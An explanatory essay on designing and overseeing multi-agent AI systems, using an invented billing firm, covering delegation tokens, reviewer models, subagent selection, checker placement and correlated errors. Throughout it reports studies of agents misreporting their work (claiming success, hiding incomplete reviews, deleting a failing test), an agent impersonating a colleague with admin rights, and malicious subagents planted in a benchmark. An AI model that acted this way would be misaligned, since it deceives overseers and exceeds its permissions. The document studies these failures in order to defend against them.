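A missed dangerous action can cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm costs 50 cents for a retry and each miss costs $20,000, the firm's estimate for an uncaught failure in its live database. The 40 false alarms would then cost $20, and the expected 1.7 misses would cost $34,000. A firm that built its own reviewer might therefore prefer to use only the first stage. At Anthropic's rates, this would prevent one more dangerous action and add about 810 false alarms, which is worthwhile if each false alarm costs less than about $26. But if people had to review all the extra blocks, approval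 fatigue would return.

The firm can also reduce the number of dangerous actions that reach the reviewer. If five of the 10 were attempts to use the payment system, withholding the credential for it from the agent would halve the expected number of misses with the same reviewer.

### How authority leaks, and how to narrow it

A service such as a database usually determines what to allow by checking an access token, a piece of data that the harness attaches to each request. Suppose the orchestrator's token allows reading invoices, changing pricing rules and issuing refunds, and the orchestrator asks a subagent to list the customers who paid twice. The simplest way to give the subagent access is to pass on the token, but then the subagent can issue refunds too, and its actions look the same as the orchestrator's in the payment log.

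An O'Reilly article calls such inherited access "ghost permissions". Its author is developing a protocol to solve this problem. In one of the article's examples, an analyst's assistant with access to customer transactions asks a second agent to summarise them. The second agent now works with customer records, although no one decided that it should. *CAPMAS* (2026) warns that if every narrow agent inherits all of a user's privileges, one agent's mistake can expose every service the user can reach.

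A subagent can make use of another agent's authority even if nobody gives it a token. Suppose the subagent that reads complaints can't issue refunds but can ask a payment agent to issue them. A customer who misleads the subagent can then get a refund they aren't owed. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The usual remedy is for the payment agent to act only on authority that arrives with the request, rather than on its own standing permission.

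Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a token that an agent can narrow before passing it on. At the billing firm, it would work like this:

1. The firm's authorisation system signs a token for the orchestrator. It covers reading all invoices, changing pricing rules and refunding up to $300, and it lasts eight hours.
2. The orchestrator derives a second token from it, which covers only reading June's invoices and lasts 30 minutes. It signs this token with its own key and ties it to the first.
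3. The subagent presents both tokens to the invoice service, with proof that it is the agent meant to hold the second.
4. The service checks that each token in the chain grants no more than the one before. If the subagent asks for a refund, the service refuses.

If A₀ is the set of actions that the first token permits, and A₁ and A₂ are the sets for the tokens derived from it, the service accepts the chain only if

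A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂

so that authority can stay the same or shrink at each handover but never grow. The service needs only the public key of the firm's authorisation system to check this, and does not have to contact it.

The established alternative is OAuth Token Exchange, which belongs to a family of standards that many services use for access tokens. The orchestrator asks a central server for a narrower token at each handover, which adds a network request and means work stops if the server is down. But the server can also cancel tokens. The protocol in Sweeney (2026), *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, keeps a server involved in every handover so that a user who withdraws permission can stop all the subagents at once. A firm whose subagents make a few payments a day should probably accept the delay, while one whose subagents make thousands of harmless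 queries may prefer tokens that expire after a few minutes.

Even with narrow tokens, someone has to decide which permissions a task needs, and a request such as "fix the double charge" doesn't specify them. Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. A subagent that may read customer records and send email can send the records to a stranger without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that existing OAuth mechanisms don't restrict such combinations or account for what the agent has already done. The firm can prevent this leak by giving the two permissions to different subagents, as long as the one with email never receives the records.

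### Where the standards stand

No agreed standard yet ensures that authority narrows each time one agent delegates to another. OAuth Token Exchange can record which agents acted for one another, but the record is only informational, and each agent isn't required to have less authority than the one before it. Sweeney also cites a flaw, disclosed in February 2026, that lets a compromised agent obtain a properly signed record of a delegation that never happened.

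Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, sped up during 2026. In June its OAuth group formally took on the topic of agents that act for users. By July, according to Sweeney, several dozen individual drafts dealt with some part of the problem. The IETF has approved one related specification for passing identity information from one organisation's systems to another's, but it doesn't limit what each agent in the chain can do. No IETF group has adopted Niyikiza's or Sweeney's proposals, which remain individual drafts.

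*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the draft with the broadest support, and its authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF group has adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own, so it still isn't a standard. It mostly explains how to apply existing standards to agents. Like MCP, it says tools should not forward the access tokens they receive. They should exchange them for new ones instead. For work inside a service, it recommends short-lived tokens tied to one transaction, including details such as the amount. It also says the language model must never have access to credentials, because an attacker could manipulate the model into revealing them. The harness should attach credentials to requests without exposing them to the model.

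The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published only a draft concept paper on agent authorization, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In March 2026, Kolhe wrote in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* that no major identity provider directly supported Macaroons or Biscuits, two existing kinds of token whose permissions the holder can narrow. Kolhe works for Okta, one of those providers. Even the principle rests on a few early proposals, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as an intuition they share, not a settled consensus.

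The billing firm can already restrict its subagents with fixed logins that its database enforces. It can create separate logins for reading invoices, changing pricing rules on a test copy and changing them in the live system, and have the harness give each subagent only the login its task requires. Fixed logins are cruder than tokens written for each task, because a subagent that needs one customer's invoice can read everyone's.

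### What the billing firm allows

The firm combines the four designs according to how much damage each action could do and how well a person could judge it:

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Read invoices, edit code on a branch, run tests on a copy of the data | No approval; a sandbox and a narrow login set the limits |
| Download a package | A reviewer model decides; the network allows only the approved package site |
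| Put new code into service | A programmer approves it after seeing the change and the test results |
| Issue a refund | A clerk approves the customer and the amount; the payment service enforces both |
| Delete payment records | No agent has a credential that permits it |

The firm keeps a person in charge of deploying code because Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

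The clerk's approval of a refund has to reach the payment service. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the agent's own window is not sufficient authorisation by itself. If the harness only records the click and then calls the payment service with a general refund token, a faulty or misled agent could request a refund without the click, or for a different amount than the clerk approved.

The other 212 customers are harder to handle, because if the firm asks the clerk to approve each refund separately, the clerk will probably stop reading long before the last one. So the firm has ordinary code calculate all the refunds and put them in one list, with the total at the top and the largest amounts first. The clerk recalculates a random sample by hand and approves the list once. The payment service then issues a token that covers only those accounts and amounts, works once per refund, and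 expires that evening.

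## Choosing subagents and placing checks between them

Narrow permissions limit the damage that a badly chosen subagent can do, but they don't make its work correct. To fix the 213 wrong invoices, the billing firm's orchestrator has to choose one or more subagents, and the firm has to decide where to check the work as it passes between them.

### How orchestrators choose

An orchestrator usually chooses from a list that gives each subagent's name, a short description and often the model it runs on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such labels influence the choice. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks based on 30 scenarios, such as a malicious add-on or a web page with planted instructions. Each task gives the orchestrator four subagents. One has private instructions to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more control, while the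 other three try to serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so any damage must come through a subagent it authorised.

The researchers tested 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses, and collected 27,826 valid runs. In some tasks they mislabeled subagents, giving them another model's name, describing them as stronger or weaker than they were, or placing them in the orchestrator's model family when they came from another developer.

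In one run with reversed family labels, a user wanted to free up disk space with a cleaning program that would delete every cache folder. The orchestrator let an outside subagent labeled as a member of the orchestrator's family run the program, and had the true family member only inspect it. Another subagent checked the action after the program had deleted the folders, and the run still ended as a success.

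Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were true and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response determined what happened rose from 18.1% to 25.3%. Mao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the label alone, because a label can change while the model behind it stays the same. But in their printed examples, the set of subagent models changed along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole increase.

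When another subagent contradicted a risky response, orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range from 48.0% to 100% across the 16 systems. When orchestrators could consult as few subagents as they liked, they received no contradicting evidence in 73.2% of tasks. Even when they had to consult all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

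Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. They hid the labels, proved to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine, or required a check before any change to the files. The table gives their score for the harm at the end of a run, where higher is worse:

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
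| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements. Most of these were about conduct during the run, such as whether the orchestrator noticed a risk. However, final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Verifying that the labels were genuine raised final harm in all three, probably because a verified label is more persuasive even though the subagent behind it is no safer. The compulsory check more than doubled the time per task in OpenCode but barely changed the harm.

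An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs. On 96 runs that experts also labelled, its agreement with them on harm was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is high enough to trust a jump from 25.9% to 74.6%, but differences of a point or two in the table may be noise.

### A record in place of a name

A model's record on similar tasks is much stronger evidence of its ability than its name or claimed skill. Suppose the billing firm's list includes a "senior billing expert" that runs on an expensive model and got six of its last ten proration repairs right. Another subagent, with no title, got 57 of 60 right. (These figures are invented.) If the two were equally good, the expert would do this badly by chance less than 1% of the time. An orchestrator that is given only the names will probably still choose the expert.

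The harness can list the subagents as A, B and C, with each one's results on each kind of task. Those results should come from a log that no subagent can write to, or an attacker could forge the record like any other label. A new subagent should be listed as having no record, and the firm can test it on old faults with known answers before giving it new ones.

The operator also has to make sure that the orchestrator receives every answer. In TrustFork, a safer response reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode but only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started all the subagents the orchestrator asked for. When all four subagents answered, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if a correction arrived before the first action, compared with 56.5% if it arrived afterwards. The harness should therefore hold back any change to files until all the answers have arrived.

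### One agent or several

Before choosing a subagent, the orchestrator should have a reason to use one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the trade-off. Handovers lose information, but an agent that does the whole job has to keep everything in its own context window and may become less accurate as the window fills. Proofs that a single agent always does at least as well as a team with the same budget assume this decline doesn't happen.

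Experiments mostly fit this account. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, with equal thinking budgets. The single agents matched or beat the teams unless the single agents' use of context had deteriorated beyond a certain point. Some gains that other studies credit to teamwork may therefore come from the teams' extra computation.

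Delegation helps most when the parts of a job don't depend on one another. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and task, again with matched budgets. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A team with an orchestrator raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, using agents that worked separately cut the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. Averaged over all the tasks, teams made almost no difference.

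Kim and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, but Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, found a similar pattern with newer ones. These are their scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Work | Single agent | Three existing team designs | Yuan and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole code project | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
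| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday office and personal tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

Their explanation is that a job divides well at a "bridge", a point where only one link connects the earlier steps to the later ones. Cutting the job there leaves little for the next agent to miss. Programming tasks had few bridges, whereas the everyday tasks averaged 2.82, which would suggest dividing them into three or four parts. Consistent with this, scores peaked with a limit of four agents. Letting subagents start their own subagents generally made results worse and used more tokens.

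Programming agents also have trouble with decisions that fall between two parts of a job. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), which covers 1,902 team programming runs, describes a rounding rule that fell between two agents' work. The agents discussed rounding in every relevant run but never agreed on it, because neither was responsible for it. The same thing could easily happen at the billing firm if one subagent calculates daily charges and another adds them up. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of agents that each added one feature to the same code succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that added both. Those pairs had no orchestrator to settle such questions, and their models are now old.

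Adding agents also helps less when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to hurt once a single agent's success rate exceeded roughly 45%. This threshold is a rough guide, since one of their team designs still gained about 3.5 points on office tasks where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time. Anthropic reported a similarly small gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on a hard web-search test, from 83.7% with one agent to 86.6% with several.

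Some orchestrators are worse than others at dividing work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which agents set up a server for a language model and earn income for every hour of chip time. When the researchers required at least five subagent tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 an hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol had kept all the work on the main chips for itself and produced a slower design. The figures appear to compare single runs, so some of the gap could be luck. In *The Harness Effect* (2026), a vendor's paper, delegation worked reliably only with the two strongest of the six models tested.

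An orchestrator's frequent use of subagents is not evidence that delegating helps. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, but switching to the harness that allowed them changed its score by less than a point.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing a proposed team by running it and the current single agent on the same tasks and comparing both success and cost. The operator should first check the logs to confirm that the team delegated, because if the orchestrator never called its subagents, the trial compared two single agents.

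The billing firm would probably keep the proration repair with one agent, because the daily charge, the rounding and the total depend on one another. It could reasonably split the past complaints of 213 customers among several agents to read, since nothing in one customer's file affects another's.

### How an error travels

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. It also describes a run from an earlier study in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

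In the 95 runs, too, errors usually started early but weren't visible until much later. Half occurred within about the first 18% of the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run. The most common error, in 42% of runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it never carried out.

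In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the orchestrator changed its next action but continued to treat the false claim as true.

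These percentages cover only failed runs, not those in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered, so we can't conclude that agents ignore 88% of warnings. Claude annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators. They did compare its results with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and in 59% of them the two were within one step of each other.

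The study also found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model supplier's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Operators should have the harness return an error when a filter stops the orchestrator. Otherwise, they may blame a subagent for an answer it never gave.

Errors can also become harder to recognise as agents rework them. For *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that turned company filings into financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures, an analyst calculated ratios and changes, a writer described the results in prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output, for example by changing a cost from $63.1 billion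 to $71.2 billion. The analyst might then use the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer might attribute that increase to supply problems.

GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the final version. Detection hardly fell at the last stage, where the reviewer changed little, which supports the idea that reworking hides errors. But part of the overall fall may have occurred because some errors were no longer in the text. Each percentage is out of all 346 errors, including any that had disappeared by that stage, and in a related experiment without any checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report.

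### Where to put the checks

In that related experiment, Singh and Pawar compared figures with the source data at different points in the chain. A single check at the end left 58.4% of the errors in the report, hardly better than no check. Checks after every handover left 16.2%. But the comparison favours checking after every handover, because those checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only report errors.

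An invented example separates the two effects. Suppose the billing firm's correction passes through five subagents, which find the affected customers, look up when each changed plan, calculate the refunds, summarise the results and write the letters. Each subagent does its part correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the others'. All five are right in 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of jobs. If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of errors, each step fails only 1% of the time, and 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of jobs end up right. A check at the end works on the 22.6% of jobs that contain an error:

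| Checks | Jobs that end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| After every step, catching 80% | 95.1% |
| At the end, catching 80% | 95.5% |
| At the end, catching 40% because rewording has hidden errors | 86.4% |
| After the first step only, catching 80% | 80.6% |

If a final check can repair the errors it finds and detects them as well as the early checks do, it works as well as checking at every step, with a fifth as much checking. The case for checking at every step therefore depends on how much the rewording hides errors from later checks. Singh and Pawar's auditor lost about 29% of its detection rate between the first stage and the last. The same proportional loss would reduce an 80% check to about 57%, and 90.2% of jobs would end up right.

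At $5 per check, checking after every step costs $20 more per job than checking once at the end. Compared with the weak final check, it prevents a bad result in 8.7% of jobs, so it is worthwhile if a bad result costs more than about $230. It is not quite worthwhile for a draft repair, where an uncaught failure costs the firm $200, but it clearly is for a change to the live database.

Singh and Pawar advise operators who can run only one check to put it after the first step. They planted every error at that step, so no other placement could have done better in their tests. In the billing example, where each step is equally likely to go wrong, a single early check is much worse than even a weak final one. Wang and colleagues' results are less one-sided. If half of all errors enter in the first fifth of a job, a check at that point that detects 80% of them catches about 40% of the total, the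 same as the weak final check. An operator should examine its own failed jobs to see where errors start before deciding where to put the check.

Carrying each refund's invoice number through all five steps can also stop rewording from hiding errors. A program can then compare the amounts in the finished letters with the database, so a final check may catch nearly as many errors as earlier checks would. When an early check finds an error, it should pass on the correct value. In about a third of the cases that Singh and Pawar's checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without supplying the right one.

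Wang and colleagues also estimated how many of the errors in their failed runs different controls could have addressed. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of them, and a precise task definition fixed at the start could have addressed 67%. Returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because the agents would usually have followed the same faulty plan again. These estimates come from reading the records, and nobody has rerun the jobs with the controls in place.

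Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator that reviewed the results. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination problems caused, so an operator shouldn't read them as failure rates. Teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

### Checkers that share the worker's mistakes

The five-step example assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely if all the agents run on the same model. If the five subagents tend to fail on the same hard jobs, more of the other jobs will have no errors, and in the extreme case 95% of all jobs are right without any checks. A checker that also tends to fail on those hard jobs is a much bigger problem, because it will miss more errors than its overall accuracy suggests.

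Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claim. The chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With unrelated errors, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. In tests of 15 open models, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. (They read the judgements from the models' internal activity with a simple classifier.)

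Suppose the billing firm's subagent wrongly accepts 5% of false statements about refunds. The firm could choose among these checkers:

| Checker | Its own error rate | Correlation | Share of the subagent's errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with unrelated errors | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 57% |
| Another family | 10% | 0.26 | 44% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 39% |

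With even a modest correlation, a check that should miss a tenth of errors misses about half. Switching to a checker from another model family helps, but in this example a more accurate checker from the same family helps more. Gorbett and colleagues' data also suggest that switching families has a limited benefit. Two models from the same family both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With a different classifier, the rate across families was slightly higher.

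Accuracy alone is not enough when choosing a checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so a better checker's errors may be more correlated with the worker's. A cheaper checker is also risky, since measurements in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) confirm that the same checker misses more errors as the worker improves.

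Orchestrators may also be more likely to heed a checker from another family. In TrustFork, orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of cases after a correction from the same family, but in only 3.3% after one from a different family.

Adding more checkers achieves less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

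k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Three such judges would be equivalent to 1.7, and adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one set of questions and better on two others.

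People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But other studies also found low counts. Ten judges were worth 3.5 votes in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and 21 were worth 2.6 in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data. The *SynthAVE* panel still beat each of its members, so a panel can be worth having. Judges in the same family had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 across families, so an operator gains more from adding a second family than from changing the prompt within the same family.

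Different models will also make the same mistake if they read the same wrong source. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that a large majority can then reflect a single error. If three of the billing firm's subagents read the same outdated copy of the database, their agreement doesn't show that the data is correct, so at least one check should use the live records.

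Gorbett and colleagues suggest an easy way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The firm asks each model, separately, whether a refund should be more than $250 and whether it should be $250 or less. Exactly one of these is true, so if two models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The method misses errors that models make consistently, such as when two models both count every month as 30 days.

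Ordinary code can catch that mistake if its author didn't make the same assumption. If the subagent that wrote the proration code also writes the test for it, the test will accept a 30-day month. The firm should have a programmer write the test from the price list instead.

When only a model can check the work, the firm can measure shared blind spots by mixing faulty repairs with good ones, as it can for its programmers. It can use real mistakes, because the new model failed 60 of the 500 comparison tasks. If a candidate checker reviews one wrong repair from each failed task and accepts 12 of the 60, its estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 32%. Testing a second candidate from another model family on the same repairs would show whether switching families is worth paying for.

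## Checking a subagent's report against the record

Suppose the billing firm's subagent finishes the repair and reports, "The invoice bug is fixed and deployed. All tests pass." The orchestrator could pass this on to the manager, or it could first look at what the subagent left behind, such as the log of its commands, the files it changed and the version of the billing software now running.

### How often reports go beyond the record

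In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for real programming work. They picked 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions in which hundreds of people used eight common coding agents. They took one work report from each session except 33 that had no report to take. They then dropped 32 reports that were outside the study's scope or that they couldn't classify, which left 435.

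One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 33% to 42%.

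All the developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so the rate at a private firm could be higher or lower. The count may also be too low, because some claims remained unresolved and the researchers may have missed others.

Of the 162 affected reports, 100 contained two or more unfaithful claims, so an orchestrator that finds one such claim should check the rest of the report for others.

Smyth and colleagues gave agents file-review jobs, and in 67.9% of runs the agent did not read every file it had been asked to review. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a complete review or left the gap out of its report, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything. Agents required to use subagents covered more files, but most of their reports on incomplete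 reviews were still misleading.

### What agents get wrong

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They found these through Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, who studied 20,574 sessions and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's work. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims into four categories:

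| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the code to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio function for a silent recording, though none of its tests had isolated that function |
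| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. The shares cover only problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the problems that nobody notices.

In many of these cases the agent had done real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the health check did succeed. A manager who checks only whether a report has some evidence behind it will often find some, and may not notice that the evidence supports a different claim.

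### Unsupported claims and deliberate lies

An agent makes an unsupported claim when it reports more than its records establish. To lie, it would also have to internally represent the claim as false and make it in order to mislead. The 37.24% does not measure how often agents lie, because Yang and colleagues checked only whether the records supported each claim. Smyth and colleagues' test likewise requires no judgement about intent.

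Evidence that an agent knowingly misstated its work has to come from something other than a mismatch with a log, such as the agent's reasoning. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests. This is much stronger evidence than a log mismatch, though an agent could also write such a summary through carelessness.

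The 2% and 37% figures are not comparable because Zhang counted severe cases per session, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim in a report, including a miscounted to-do list.

Whether the subagent was careless or deceptive affects what the billing firm should do next, but not whether it should accept the repair, because the customer pays $500 either way. A careless subagent may improve if the orchestrator tells it to attach evidence to each claim. A deceptive one could choose only the evidence that supports its claims, so the orchestrator needs logs that the subagent can't edit or select from.

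### What a false claim costs

In the cases that users challenged, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The slowest tenth took more than 32 minutes.

These times leave out how long the user spent reading the answer and deciding what to write, so they understate the human effort. They also cover only false claims that someone challenged. If nobody at the billing firm questions "fixed and deployed", the firm could send wrong invoices for another month.

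### An automated detector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the records that preceded it. It splits the report into claims, looks for evidence on each one with the four categories as a guide, and returns a verdict with its reasons. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The counts below follow from the percentages they published:

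| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, which for FaithDetector is 421 out of 463, or 90.9%. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it flags, 421 out of 484, or 87.0%. The F1 score combines them:

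F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 88.9% for unfaithful claims. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, so the more common class doesn't dominate. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 79% of these claims, but its macro-F1 would be 44%.

The error rates are more useful to an operator. FaithDetector misses 13% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 2.2% of faithful ones. About one in 30 of the claims it passes is unfaithful. That is accurate enough to help a programmer decide which reports to open first, but not to approve a change to the live billing system.

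The researchers who built FaithDetector also labelled the claims, so the detector and the labels may share mistakes. The test also doesn't show why FaithDetector did better than the plain request. The categories may have helped, or the plain request may have done worse mainly because it didn't include an instruction to examine every claim.

Older models were poor at a similar task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read transcripts of customer-service jobs and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Given one real success and one false claim of success, even the best setup would rate the false claim as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages swayed the judges even when the judges had the full task specification. Newer models may be less easily swayed,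 but an orchestrator can reduce the risk by reading the records before the subagent's conclusion.

### Why passing tests are not enough

A report that "all tests pass" can be true even when the repair is bad. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent systems on 150 programming tasks that involved security weaknesses. From 1,030 usable runs, they confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed the available functional checks but was insecure.

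In one task, an agent had to repair code that let an attacker run commands on the computer. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task required, and in 36 it added one that an attacker could get around. In the other 52, it introduced a new weakness, and 32 of these were in configuration. Systems with several agents often went beyond the requested repair and produced settings and build files that the tests might never exercise. Many of these systems had a reviewer agent, but it rarely flagged the problem.

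Bai and colleagues tested only Python and used only GPT-4o-mini, which is now very old. They also chose tasks to find varied kinds of failure, so 170 out of 1,030 is not an estimate of how often today's agents write insecure code. But even with a better model, a test gives no information about a file it never uses. The billing subagent could correct the proration and also leave behind a debugging page that shows customers' invoices to anyone with the address, and every pricing test would still pass. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend scanning everything an agent produces, not just the file it was asked to repair.

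Current models also pass many tests without finishing the job. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests in a simulated software company but fully completed fewer than 8% of 101 assignments. The gap is probably partly due to the fact that one missed requirement can leave an assignment unfinished even when most tests pass. The simulation also scattered the requirements among 26 colleagues, so an agent could easily miss one.

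### Proof that does not depend on the worker

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how MewDesign, which sells an AI design product, organises its coding agents so that none can declare its own work finished. Separate agents plan a change, write it, review it and release it for testing.

The first safeguard is to tie evidence to an exact version of the code. Programmers save their work in commits, each of which has its own identifying hash. Every piece of evidence at MewDesign names the claim it supports, the commit, who or what checked it, the result and the time. If H is the current commit, a task can close only when each required claim q has some piece of evidence e for which

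e.claim = q, e.version = H and e.result = pass

If someone changes a single line, H changes and the old evidence no longer counts. The same applies to human approvals, since each one covers one action on one version and can be used only once.

The second is to judge completion from a source other than the worker. As with a refund, a service that accepts a deployment request may only have queued it. MewDesign's release agent therefore checks which version is running, whether it is healthy, what its logs contain and whether a user-visible feature works.

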